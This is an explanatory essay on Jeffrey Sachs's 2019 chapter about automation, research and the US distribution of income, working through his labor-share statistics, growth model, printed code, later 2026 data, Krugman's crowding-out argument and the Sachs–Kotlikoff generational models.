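# Jeffrey Sachs on Research, Structural Transformation and the Distribution of Income under AI

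## The chapter and the income statistics behind it

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, has written since 2012 about how automation affects the distribution of income. In *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, Sachs (2019) argues that machines and software have been shifting income in the United States from workers to the owners of capital for decades, and that artificial intelligence is likely to extend the shift to educated workers. The work dates from a September 2017 conference on the economics of AI. The University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019 as chapter 13 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research volume edited by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Its statistics stop around 2016, so it doesn't reflect experience with chatbots or coding agents.

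Much of the chapter consists of official US statistics on income, schooling and research. The rest is a general equilibrium model, in which all wages, prices and investments adjust to one another at once. Sachs calls the model "a work in progress", and he had not yet fitted its simulations to US data. He also postponed examining how automation affects successive generations, which he had studied in separate papers with Laurence Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda. The chapter proposes no redistribution.

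The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest is the capital share. Automation is the use of machines or software to replace human labor in a task. Human capital is the skills people acquire through schooling and training, which earn a return as machines do. Official statistics count a surgeon's salary as labor income, but much of it is a return on years of training, which Sachs wants to count as capital income. Structural transformation is the movement of output and jobs between sectors, here from goods to professional services. Skill-biased technical change raises demand for educated workers relative to others, as when a factory buys robots that replace assemblers but still needs its engineers.

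### Balanced growth as a mirage

Sachs is arguing against an old picture of growth. In Robert Solow's model, technology makes each worker more productive at a steady rate, and wages grow at the same rate as output per worker. The labor share is average pay divided by output per worker, so it stays constant if both grow by 2 percent a year. The return on capital is also constant. In 1957, Nicholas Kaldor listed such regularities among the "stylized facts" of long-run growth, the broad patterns that a theory ought to explain.

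The pattern has visibly failed since about 2000, as productivity has kept growing while pay per worker has stagnated. Sachs goes further, writing that balanced growth "was always a mirage." On his account, automation had been putting pressure on the labor share long before 2000, but two things hid it. The labor share moved in opposite directions in different sectors, and these changes cancelled out. He also writes in his abstract that the official statistics included the income from human capital in the income of labor. Sector data can test the first explanation, but the second depends on how labor income is defined.

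For the sector data, Sachs divides employee compensation by compensation plus operating surplus. Operating surplus is roughly what remains for a business's owners after they have paid staff, suppliers and production taxes. He sorts the economy into five sectors and rates each by how much schooling its work requires and how predictable that work is. Predictable work that needs little schooling has been the easiest to automate.

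| Sector | Schooling required | Predictability of work | Labor share, 1987 to mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods production | Low to moderate | High | Fell from 61.7 to 48.9 percent |
| Basic business services (trade, transport, utilities) | Moderate | Moderate to high | Fell from 66.3 to 60.1 percent |
| Personal services | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Unchanged |
| Professional services | High | Low | Rose |
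| Government | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Rose |

A hypothetical economy with two sectors shows how the cancelling works. At the start, goods production makes up 40 percent of income and has a labor share of 62 percent, while services make up 60 percent of income and have a labor share of 60 percent. The national labor share is 0.40 × 62 + 0.60 × 60 = 60.8 percent. Some decades later, goods make up only 25 percent of income and their labor share has dropped to 49 percent, while services make up 75 percent of income and their labor share has risen to 66 percent. The national labor share is now 0.25 × 49 + 0.75 × 66, or about 61.8 percent, which is about one point higher than at the start even though the labor share in goods production fell by 13 points.

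The shrinking of the goods sector explains only part of this. If services had kept their labor share of 60 percent while the sectors' weights shifted, the national figure would have fallen to about 57 percent. Sachs's masking effect therefore also needs the labor share within services to rise, and that rise is the less reliable part of his data. *Back to the Surplus* (2022), a study of growth and distribution in the postwar US economy, finds that the labor share kept rising after the 1980s only in sectors where the official figures for value added rest on questionable imputations. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) raises the same doubt about specific service industries. Government also fits poorly, because Sachs rates its work as no less predictable than basic business services, yet its labor share rose. Accounting may explain that rise better than automation does, since government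 agencies earn almost no profit and the national accounts record little for them besides pay and depreciation.

### Schooling, research and the five stylized facts

Giandrea and Sprague (2017) point out in *Estimating the U.S. labor share* that the labor share includes the compensation of highly paid chief executives along with that of low-wage workers. To show how labor income is divided among workers, Sachs uses census data on earnings by education. From 1975, the part going to workers without a bachelor's degree fell from 72.7 to 46.1 percent. The part going to workers with only a bachelor's degree rose from 14.3 to 29.6 percent, and the part going to those with advanced degrees rose from 12.9 to 23.4 percent.

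Most of the fall in less educated workers' share of labor income reflects their shrinking share of the workforce rather than lower relative pay. Workers without a bachelor's degree were 83.4 percent of all workers in 1975 and 64.3 percent in 2016. If the pay gaps between the three groups had stayed at their 1975 levels, this change alone would have reduced their share of labor income to about 49 percent, not far above the actual 46.1 percent. Sachs could reply that automation contributed to the shift, since he thinks people stayed in school partly in response to the pay gap it had opened. But he also credits government spending on education, and the data do not separate the two effects.

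Sachs's series for real earnings is better evidence of a worsening position. Average earnings for workers without a bachelor's degree had not grown since the mid-1970s. Graduates' earnings grew until around 2000 and then stalled, and those of advanced-degree holders even declined somewhat. Skill-biased technical change fits the period from the mid-1970s to 2000 much better than the years after.

Behind all this Sachs puts research. Spending on research and development roughly doubled as a share of GDP, from about 1.3 percent in the early 1950s to 2.6 percent, and the stock of intellectual property grew from around 4.5 to 14 percent of GDP. He sees digital information as a general purpose technology on the scale of the steam engine or electricity, and rising research as the force that drives structural transformation. In place of Kaldor's regularities he proposes five of his own:

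1. In sectors that automate, the share of income going to capital rises over time, especially if capital includes human capital.
2. The share of national income going to low-skilled labor falls and the share going to high-skilled labor rises.
3. Sectors differ because automation reaches them at different times, spreading from low-skill, predictable tasks toward high-skill, less predictable ones.
4. Automation reflects the growing weight of science and technology in the economy, in research spending, intellectual property and the expertise of the workforce.
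5. AI is likely to shift income from medium-skilled and high-skilled workers to the owners of business capital.

The fifth is a forecast, and it departs from the second. Sachs argues that educated workers have gained from automation so far, but he expects them to lose to the owners of machines, software and patents under AI. Earlier that year, *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy* (Sachs, 2017), his slides for an AI conference at Asilomar in California, had drawn the same distinction more starkly. He divided income into labor, human capital and physical capital, estimated that labor's share had fallen from roughly 50 to 30 percent, and called a decisive shift against both labor and human capital by 2050 "one realistic possibility". These were rough estimates, and the chapter has no data series to replace them. The broad version of his thesis, which counts graduates' extra pay as capital income,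 therefore rests on the education data rather than a measured share of income.

### Automation and its rivals

These statistics show trends but don't establish that automation caused them. Sachs acknowledges that growing monopoly power, weaker unions and foreign trade could also have produced them, though he judges automation "likely to be the most important" cause.

The rival causes would produce much the same pattern. Goods production is the easiest sector both to automate and to move abroad. The literature review in *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes how rich countries kept the capital-intensive stages of production and sent the labor-intensive stages elsewhere, which lowers the labor share at home even without automation. The review also covers work on "superstar" firms, large companies that pay out a small part of their revenue in wages. In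 manufacturing, the labor share of the typical firm rose by 3 percentage points while the share for the whole industry fell by 20, because output moved toward firms where the labor share was already low. Sachs's point about sectors also applies to firms within a sector, so the labor share in goods production can fall even if the average producer has not replaced its workers.

Monopoly power is also a problematic explanation, because if it were the main cause, pure profit should have grown as a share of income. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) puts profit at a roughly constant 18 percent of GDP from 1970 to 2020, while the labor share fell from about 69 to 62 percent, and concludes that the return on capital absorbed most of the loss. This supports Sachs if the large listed companies in its data represent the whole economy. *Back to the Surplus* tests automation more directly. Its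 model of the postwar economy holds everything at 1978–1983 values except the rate of automation, which it raises to the 1996–2001 level. The labor share then falls and investment rises, as they did in reality. This makes automation a plausible cause, but a calibrated model can show only that a cause would be sufficient. To isolate the effect of automation, one would want to compare firms or industries that faced the same imports and unions but automated at different rates, which the chapter does not do.

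### Intellectual property in the accounts

A more basic challenge is that the decline in the labor share may come from a change in accounting. Until 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, treated business spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. It then began to count software as investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and artistic originals, revising the older figures to match. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, calculated how these changes affect the labor share.

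Suppose a firm pays programmers $100 to write software for its own use. Under the old rule, the wages are only a cost. Under the new rule, the firm has also produced an asset worth $100, so its measured output rises by $100. Wages are the same under both rules, and the bureau assigns the entire extra $100 to capital. The labor share is therefore lower under the new rule, and the gap widens as long as investment in intellectual property grows faster than output, as it has. Such investment rose from 8 percent of all investment in 1947 to 27 percent in 2017.

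In Koh and colleagues' totals for private industry, employee compensation fell from 51.1 percent of value added in 1947 to 49.8 percent in 2017 when intellectual property is counted as investment. Under the old rule, it rose from 51.5 to 52.3 percent. In annual figures for the whole economy, they find no trend in the labor share under the old rule. In the 2020 *Econometrica* version, which covers 90 years, they still say that the new accounting entirely explains the decline in the labor share.

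Sachs cites an earlier version of this work, and it supports him on two points. Equitable Growth's *Intellectual property and the decline of the U.S. labor share* notes that the decline in these data began right after the Second World War, as one would expect if balanced growth was an illusion. The decline also comes from software and research, which are central to Sachs's account.

But it does not support his mechanism. The 2015 version, *Labor Share Decline and the Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products*, finds that the labor share is constant over 65 years when only structures and equipment, which includes assembly-line robots, count as capital. The accounting effect also appears whether new software replaces clerks or a research program yields a new drug, so it cannot show that machines displaced anyone. And it depends on assigning all the income from intellectual property to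 capital. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution (2019), the economists call for "less arbitrary and extreme assumptions" about who receives that income. Sachs's data date from November 2016, after both revisions, so part of his 13-point fall in goods production probably comes from the accounting effect too.

### The labor share in 2026

Koh and colleagues' data end in 2017, and the best-known labor share series has dropped considerably since. It fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The high was 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The share kept falling in the third quarter, when it was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics,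 *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). Employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter, and *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

The 52.8 percent cannot be compared directly with Sachs's figures to measure the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers only nonfarm business, which is about three-quarters of the economy and excludes government. It assigns the self-employed the average employee's hourly wage and counts that as labor income, whereas Sachs's formula counts everything they earn as operating surplus. Sachs also subtracts production taxes, such as sales taxes and tariffs, from the total before dividing, and the bureau does not. DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*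 gives the figures needed to apply Sachs's formula. In the second quarter of 2026, compensation was 50.4 percent of gross domestic income and production taxes were 7.0 percent, so his ratio would be 50.4 divided by 93.0, or about 54 percent.

DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, believe the official series exaggerates the fall in labor's share. Its method for the self-employed assigned less than a fifth of their income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, whom Sachs also cites, had already blamed this method for a third of the apparent decline, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. DiSalvo and York prefer to leave out depreciation and taxes, since nobody receives them as income. Leaving out depreciation also removes most of the effect of intellectual property, because depreciation offset $714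 billion of the $829 billion that businesses invested in intellectual property in 2017. On their measure, employee compensation rose from about 69 percent of net private income in the late 1940s to 75 percent in the 1970s, and has now fallen back to 68.3 percent.

Even so, their numbers partly support Sachs. The share of income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 13 percent in the late 1940s to 17 percent in 2000 and 22.6 percent today, so it was growing before 2000 and has grown faster since. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, similarly thinks that changes in measurement explain part of the fall in the official labor share series, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

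The recent figures provide much less evidence about AI. The largest jump in capital's part of net income came in 2020 and 2021, before generative AI tools were on the market. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr sees signs that AI is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors but "relatively little displacement" overall so far. Supporting Sachs's fifth stylized fact would require evidence that educated workers in particular are losing income to the owners of AI systems. A national labor share cannot provide that evidence because it combines educated workers' pay with everyone else's.

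## A model of machines, schooling and research

A model can show how automation alone would affect wages and profits, an effect that national statistics cannot isolate. Sachs starts with an industry in which machines compete with unskilled workers. He then allows workers to go to school and scientists to improve the machines.

### Machines that do unskilled work

The industry is goods production. It uses production work (P), such as assembly, nonproduction work (N), such as management and sales, and buildings (B). Its output is

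Q = P^a N^b B^(1−a−b)

where a and b are fractions that add up to less than 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. In a competitive market, each exponent is also the share of income that the input earns. If a is 0.4, production work earns 40 percent of income no matter how much of it there is.

Workers without a bachelor's degree, whom Sachs calls unskilled, do the production work. Intermediate workers, who have a bachelor's degree but no higher one, do the nonproduction work. Machines such as assembly-line robots can also do production work, and one unit of machines does as much as t workers. With L unskilled workers and M units of machines,

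P = L + tM

Past saving fixes the total stock of capital, K. Its owners divide it between buildings, B, and machines, M, so K = B + M, and they invest in whichever earns more.

Suppose that all capital is in buildings. Buildings earn the share 1−a−b of output, so each unit earns (1−a−b)Q/K. Each unskilled worker earns aQ/L. A machine does the work of t workers and would therefore earn t times that wage. Owners start buying machines when taQ/L exceeds (1−a−b)Q/K. Output cancels out, which leaves the threshold

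t* = (1−a−b)L / (aK)

Equation 9 in the chapter omits the a in the denominator, and Equation 7, for the return to capital, prints M where B belongs, but neither error affects the argument. The threshold is lower where capital is plentiful relative to unskilled labor, so a rich country would automate earlier than a poor one with the same technology.

Once t passes the threshold, owners move capital out of buildings and into machines until both earn the same return. Production work becomes more plentiful, so each unit adds less to output, and the unskilled wage falls. Intermediate workers gain because machines cannot do their work and there is more production for them to manage. The return to capital rises because each machine does more and buildings have become scarcer.

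For example, let a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, and let K and the number of workers in each group equal 1. The threshold is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The printed formula gives 0.3, but at that productivity a machine would earn 0.12 and a building 0.30, so nobody would buy a machine. The table shows what happens as t rises from 0.75 to 3.

| | t = 0.75 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in machines | 0 | 0.43 |
| Output | 1.00 | 1.18 |
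| Unskilled wage | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate wage | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Return to capital | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Capital share of income | 30 percent | 52.5 percent |

Output grows by 18 percent, but workers' total earnings fall from 0.70 to 0.56. Intermediate workers receive 30 percent of income in both columns because b is 0.3. Capital and unskilled workers divide the other 70 percent in the ratio of tK to L, which is 3 to 1 when t is 3. The entire increase in capital's share therefore comes out of unskilled workers' share, and capital's share cannot exceed 70 percent as long as machines do only unskilled work.

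The example is artificial in that unskilled workers start out earning more than graduates. Sachs allows graduates to take production jobs, and in this example they would do so until everyone earned about 0.35. Better machines would then cut the unskilled wage from 0.35 to 0.21 and leave graduates roughly where they began. The loss to unskilled workers is therefore more robust than the gain to intermediate workers.

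More saving would not help the unskilled either. If K doubles and t stays at 3, their wage drops further, to 0.17, because owners put at least half of the new capital into machines while the number of intermediate workers stays the same.

Sachs also includes an equation for machines that do nonproduction work, but initially sets their productivity to zero. Raising it to 3 as well gives a simple version of his forecast about AI. The intermediate wage falls from 0.35 to 0.24, the unskilled wage recovers slightly to 0.24, and the capital share rises to 60 percent. That share is also no longer capped at 70 percent, and nearly all income would go to capital if machines were good enough at both kinds of work.

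### Schooling

So far the number of workers in each group has been fixed. Sachs next assumes that savings can pay either for new capital or for turning an unskilled worker into an intermediate one. The training costs c, which includes both tuition and the earnings a student gives up. Spending c on capital brings in r × c a year, where r is the return to capital. Spending it on training brings in the difference between the two wages. People therefore keep training until

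r × c = intermediate wage − unskilled wage

Better machines raise the return to capital, which draws savings away from schooling, but they also widen the wage gap, which draws savings toward it. Sachs expects the wage gap to matter more in practice, partly because a higher return to capital would probably increase overall saving. If the return to capital then stayed at its old level, schooling would bring the wage gap back to its original size.

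In the example, the wage gap after automation is 0.15. If training costs 0.1, a gap of about 0.06 is enough to make it worthwhile, so unskilled workers enroll. With K held at 1, about 24 percent of them train before the gap narrows to that level. The unskilled wage rises from 0.21 to 0.22, and the intermediate wage falls from 0.35 to 0.29.

In this model, schooling reduces inequality among workers, but labor's share of income falls from 47.5 to about 44 percent. Intermediate workers still receive 30 percent of income, now divided among more people, while the remaining unskilled workers are fewer and receive a smaller part of the rest.

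Sachs treats the cost of training as fixed, but much of that cost is the wages students give up, which would fall along with the unskilled wage. That would make schooling cheaper just as automation made it more attractive, so the model may understate how many people enroll.

### Research that improves the machines

In the last version of the model, the machines improve because people do research. Sachs adds highly skilled workers with advanced degrees, who work in research, university teaching, health care or professional consultancy. Part of the machines' productivity wears out each period, and research adds to it:

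next period's t = this period's t × (1 − depreciation) + research output

Research output depends on the number of researchers, the buildings they use and their efficiency, θ. A rise in θ represents a scientific breakthrough, such as Sachs's example of the invention of the transistor and the computer, which made physicists and engineers far more productive after the Second World War. Because t depreciates, a constant amount of research does not improve machines forever. With depreciation of 5 percent, t levels off at 20 times the research output per period.

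Sachs also expects machines to do research. "The inventors of ultrasmart machines will eventually put themselves out of business," he writes, or at least see their wages drop sharply. But his printed equation for research has no term for machines. His equation for health care does, and it adds the machines' work to that of doctors and other highly skilled staff, just as robots add to unskilled work on the assembly line. A similar term in the research equation would put researchers in the position of the unskilled workers in the example. It would also create recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which better machines do more research, which produces better machines.

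In 2017 Sachs thought that machines had mostly helped researchers rather than replaced them. AI now does a noticeable part of the research on AI. METR, an AI evaluation group, studied this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper,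 that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development in general.

In Sachs's model, faster research could come from machines that replace researchers, which would lower their pay, or from a rise in θ, which would make each researcher more valuable. Faster research alone therefore doesn't show that researchers are worse off. Distinguishing the two causes would take data on researchers' pay and on how many researchers companies hire.

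### The two simulations

Sachs ran two simulations of an economy with schooling and research. In the first, research becomes permanently more productive in period 5, and machines can replace only unskilled workers. Sachs compares this to the 1950s through the 2010s. People in the model know from period 1 what is coming, so they start getting more schooling before the machines improve. Once the machines improve, the unskilled wage falls and other groups' wages rise. More people then go to school because of the wage gap, which tends to restore the old relative wages. By the end, the unskilled share of the workforce is much smaller, as in the US education data.

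The second simulation adds a similar improvement in machines that do intermediate work, starting in period 10. People with a bachelor's degree now go on to an advanced degree, leaving only unskilled and highly skilled workers. The labor share dips around period 5, rises steeply around period 10 as skilled wages rise, and then falls sharply as more people qualify for skilled work and skilled wages fall.

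If the model is right, the labor share can rise while highly skilled workers are still scarce, so a rise in current statistics would not rule out that AI is about to lower it. This also makes the theory harder to refute with a few years of data.

The highly skilled do well for so long partly because the computer code assumes that machines need highly skilled staff and intellectual property to run them. Automation therefore creates jobs for people with advanced degrees. In the basic equations, by contrast, a robot works by itself. Sachs's fifth stylized fact is that AI will shift income away from people with advanced degrees too. That shift would require machines that can do their work, but neither simulation includes such machines, and all the researchers in the code are human.

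The model also assumes that everyone can earn an advanced degree, though Sachs calls it an "obvious fact" that not all students have the aptitude for one. If only some people could qualify, they would have a permanent pay advantage, and displaced graduates who couldn't qualify would have to take lower-level jobs. The model therefore probably understates inequality among workers.

### The printed code

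The chapter prints the equations, parameters and starting values of the simulations in GAMS, a programming language for economic models. The printed code does not reproduce either simulation. GAMS skips any line that begins with an asterisk, including all the lines that would switch on the technology shocks, so research productivity stays at 0.01 in every period. Removing the asterisk from one line would raise it to 1 for intermediate-skill machines from period 10, as in the second simulation. But no line, with or without an asterisk, raises it for unskilled work in period 5. Sachs presumably ran another version to draw his graphs.

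The formula for the labor share is also inconsistent. The numerator includes the wages of all intermediate workers, but the denominator, total income, leaves out the wages of those outside goods production, namely teachers, health workers and people studying for advanced degrees. This overstates the labor share while there are many such workers, and the error shrinks as the intermediate group disappears. If the graph came from this formula, it exaggerates the final fall by an unknown amount.

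The code omits some of the economy that Sachs describes. He argues that medical breakthroughs increase spending on health care, which raises demand for doctors. But the code fixes health care output at 0.01, and an equation that would let it grow with technology is commented out. The code also leaves out consultancy. The simulations therefore show people moving between levels of schooling but show little of the structural transformation in the chapter's title.

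The model's most important simplification is that, in effect, one planner with perfect foresight chooses investment, schooling and research to maximize the discounted value of consumption in the whole economy. Workers and owners have no separate budgets, so a fall in wages cannot leave workers with too little to save or to pay for school. Better technology cannot make the planner worse off, because the planner is free to ignore it. The model can therefore show the labor share falling, but it cannot show one generation becoming poorer as a result, which is the subject of Sachs's papers with Kotlikoff, Benzell and LaGarda.

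Sachs describes his results as "wholly qualitative" and does not estimate how far or how fast the US labor share might fall. He lists ten steps to take once the model is fitted to US data. Several would address the gaps above, such as finding out which machines replace which occupations, allowing for students' aptitudes and borrowing costs, and modeling successive generations. Others would add things the model lacks altogether, including monopoly profits from patents, the advantages companies like Google and Amazon gain from large amounts of data, and people leaving the workforce or choosing more leisure.

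### Crowding out other investment

In the worked example with a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, 43 percent of capital moves from buildings to machines. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that data centers are causing something similar in the United States. When an economy is close to full employment, heavy borrowing for one purpose raises interest rates and makes other projects unaffordable. Economists call this crowding out and usually attribute it to government deficits.

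His follow-up, *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026), turns this into an argument about wages. A large data center costs about $8 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses. He expects the result to be weaker demand for labor that holds down wages, rather than ten million unemployed, and in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) he adds that real wages could conceivably fall.

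Krugman calls AI capital-biased, meaning that it raises the share of income going to owners of capital, but his mechanism doesn't require machines to replace anyone. Suppose that in the example the same 43 percent of capital goes into data centers that do no production work and earn the same return as buildings. Both groups of workers have fewer buildings to work with, and their wages fall by about 15 percent. The labor share falls from 70 to 57 percent. Graduates lose along with other workers, whereas in Sachs's version they gain at first.

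The investment figures partly support Krugman. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that private investment other than data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and that factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. So spending on data centers has not raised that share, much as in Sachs's model, where the stock of capital is fixed.

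AI is only one reason that other investment fell. The Minneapolis Fed points out that interest rates are also high because of the fight against inflation, which would have hurt housing even without AI. The fall in other investment, 0.7 percent of GDP, is also smaller than the boom in spending on data centers and their equipment, which is 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of that extra spending goes on imports, which limits how much the buildout competes for American workers and materials. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage point. These are effects of the construction boom, so they don't test Krugman's forecast for wages once the data centers are finished.

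The same is true of *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, a reply by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) to an earlier post by Krugman. Smith shows that construction employment has grown since late 2022 and that construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022, but those jobs last only while construction continues.

A bigger problem with Krugman's figure of ten million is that it depends on what the money would otherwise have built. He says housing is one of the main things data centers displace, but a finished house employs hardly anyone, so the more housing they displace, the fewer permanent jobs they eliminate. Counting a data center's staff also leaves out the people who use its output. A power station employs few people for its cost too, but factories run on its electricity. Whether AI capital lowers wages depends mostly on whether the businesses that rent it hire more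 people or fewer, which Krugman's calculation doesn't cover.

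## How better machines can harm later generations, and what redistribution does

Sachs's papers with Kotlikoff, Benzell and LaGarda replace the chapter's single planner with overlapping generations, in which young workers and older owners of capital live at the same time but have separate budgets. Better technology can then leave some generations worse off than they would have been without it, which Sachs and Kotlikoff call immiserizing productivity.

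### Young workers and old owners

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods of roughly thirty years each. The young have no skills or property. They earn an unskilled wage, spend part of it, and save the rest by buying machines or paying for training. In old age they live on what their machines and skills earn, and they leave nothing to their children. Machines and skills last only one period, so each generation must pay for new ones from its own wages.

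When machines improve, they can replace young workers, whose wages fall, while the old become richer. The old spend their extra income. The young do all the saving and now have less to save, so the next generation inherits an economy with fewer machines and skills.

Better machines do not always lower the unskilled wage. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses switch between two inputs. If the relative price of an input rises by 1 percent and businesses then use 3 percent less of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 3. In this model, machines and unskilled workers together do basic work, which businesses combine with skilled work. The unskilled wage falls if

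elasticity between machines and unskilled workers > (elasticity between basic and skilled work) / (skilled workers' share of income)

If the elasticity of substitution between basic and skilled work is 1 and skilled workers receive 40 percent of income, the threshold is 2.5. Below 2.5, cheaper basic work expands production enough to raise the unskilled wage despite competition from machines.

Sachs and Kotlikoff illustrate the harm with machines that are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers. Output is Q = 10 × N^0.6 × S^0.4, where N is basic work and S is skills. The paper gives the first exponent as 0.5, but its figures can be reproduced only with 0.6, as Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras found in *Automation and Welfare*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund working paper. There is one unit of unskilled labor, and each of the M units of machines does as much as u workers, so N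 = 1 + uM. The young save half their wage. In period 3, u rises unexpectedly from 1 to 10.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity (u) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines (M) | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills (S) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Output | 18.11 | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
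| Lifetime welfare of people young in this period | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Only people who were young in period 2 gain. They earned the old wage and then retired as owners of the new machines. People born from period 4 onward are about 20 percent worse off than if machines had never improved.

Welfare here is the geometric mean of consumption in youth and in old age, which is the square root of their product. At first, people consume 2.55 when young and 13.0 when old, which gives a welfare of 5.76. Later generations consume 1.02 and 20.6, which gives 4.58. Their total lifetime consumption is higher, at 21.6 instead of 15.6, so they would count as better off by that measure, but their welfare is lower because they consume so little when young.

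The fall in saving also matters less in this example than the paper's account suggests. Savers hold machines and skills in the proportion that gives both the same return, and that proportion alone determines the wage, so the wage would end up at 2.03 however much people saved. Lower saving explains why output falls back from 51.88 to 22.66, but the wage falls because machines are better and savers move from skills into machines.

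Sachs and Kotlikoff compare median incomes by age as evidence that automation favors the old. Men aged 45 to 54 had 4 percent more income than men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41 percent more in 2011. For women, the gap narrowed after 1970, from 15 to 11 percent. Sachs and Kotlikoff suggest that men were more exposed to the loss of factory jobs, but foreign competition could also explain that loss.

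### A public stake in the machines

Since the economy can produce more than before, it should be possible to make everyone better off. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government take 0.25 of the 1.13 units of machines from the old in period 3, which is 22 percent, although the paper says 18. It keeps this stake invested, replaces the machines as they wear out, and pays the remaining income to the young of each generation. The generation that pays the levy still has welfare of 10.48, far above the original 5.76, and later generations reach 16.40.

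The output and wage rows for this case are unreliable, because they repeat the figures from the case without the levy. Solving the model again gives long-run output of about 77 rather than 22.66, and welfare of about 15.5 for later generations, so the remedy still works. The wage does stay at 2.03, for the reason given above. About 70 percent of young people's income then comes from the government, so the policy compensates them for low wages without raising them.

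The levy also works better because savers do not expect it. If they did, they could put more money into skills, which the government does not take.

### Robots that work alone

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, reduce the condition for long-run harm to a short formula. Their simplest economy makes a single good in two ways. Ordinary firms use workers and machines, and capital receives the share e of their income. Other firms use only robots. When robots improve, investors move money out of ordinary machines until both investments pay the same. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and a 1 percent improvement in robots lowers the wage by e/(1−e) percent. It also raises the return on savings by 1 percent, but people benefit from that only in proportion to how much they save. Later generations therefore lose if

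e/(1−e) > saving rate

If capital's share is one third, the left side is 0.5, so better robots harm anyone who saves less than half of what they earn when young. The same test works for the earlier example, with the share of skills in place of e. The left side is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is more than the saving rate of 0.5. The paper misprints the exponent in that example as 0.5, which would make the left side 1 and the loss about 44 percent instead of 20.

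Sachs and colleagues then simulate an economy that also has services only people can provide. The young save 30 percent of their income, and robot productivity rises from 1.25 to 2. By the paper's formulas, the wage falls by about a fifth. A tax of about 70 percent on retirees' capital income pays for a grant that restores young people's income to its old level. For every dollar they saved, retirees get back about $1.31 after tax, up from $1.25 before the robots improved. So both groups gain, but compensating the young uses up most of the benefit.

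The tax does so little damage because people in the model save the same fraction of their income whatever return they expect. Even a 70 percent tax therefore does not discourage saving.

Large improvements in robots can help later generations even when small ones harm them. Once robots make all the goods, every worker provides services. Further improvements make retirees richer, and they spend part of the gain on services. Because the number of workers is fixed, the price of services rises, and wages can rise with it. Higher wages lead to more saving and more robots. With the paper's parameter values, this growth sustains itself once robot productivity passes about 7.6. In a simulation with four successive improvements, the first two lower the welfare of later generations, the third starts a cycle of better-off and worse-off generations, and the fourth brings indefinite growth, so several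 generations could lose before the benefits arrive.

### Code that replaces coders

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015, revised 2018) studies educated workers who compete with their own past work. In the model, firms make goods with physical capital and code, and provide services with labor. "High-tech" workers can write code or work in services. At first, code is useless after one generation. Then a technical advance keeps 70 percent of it useful.

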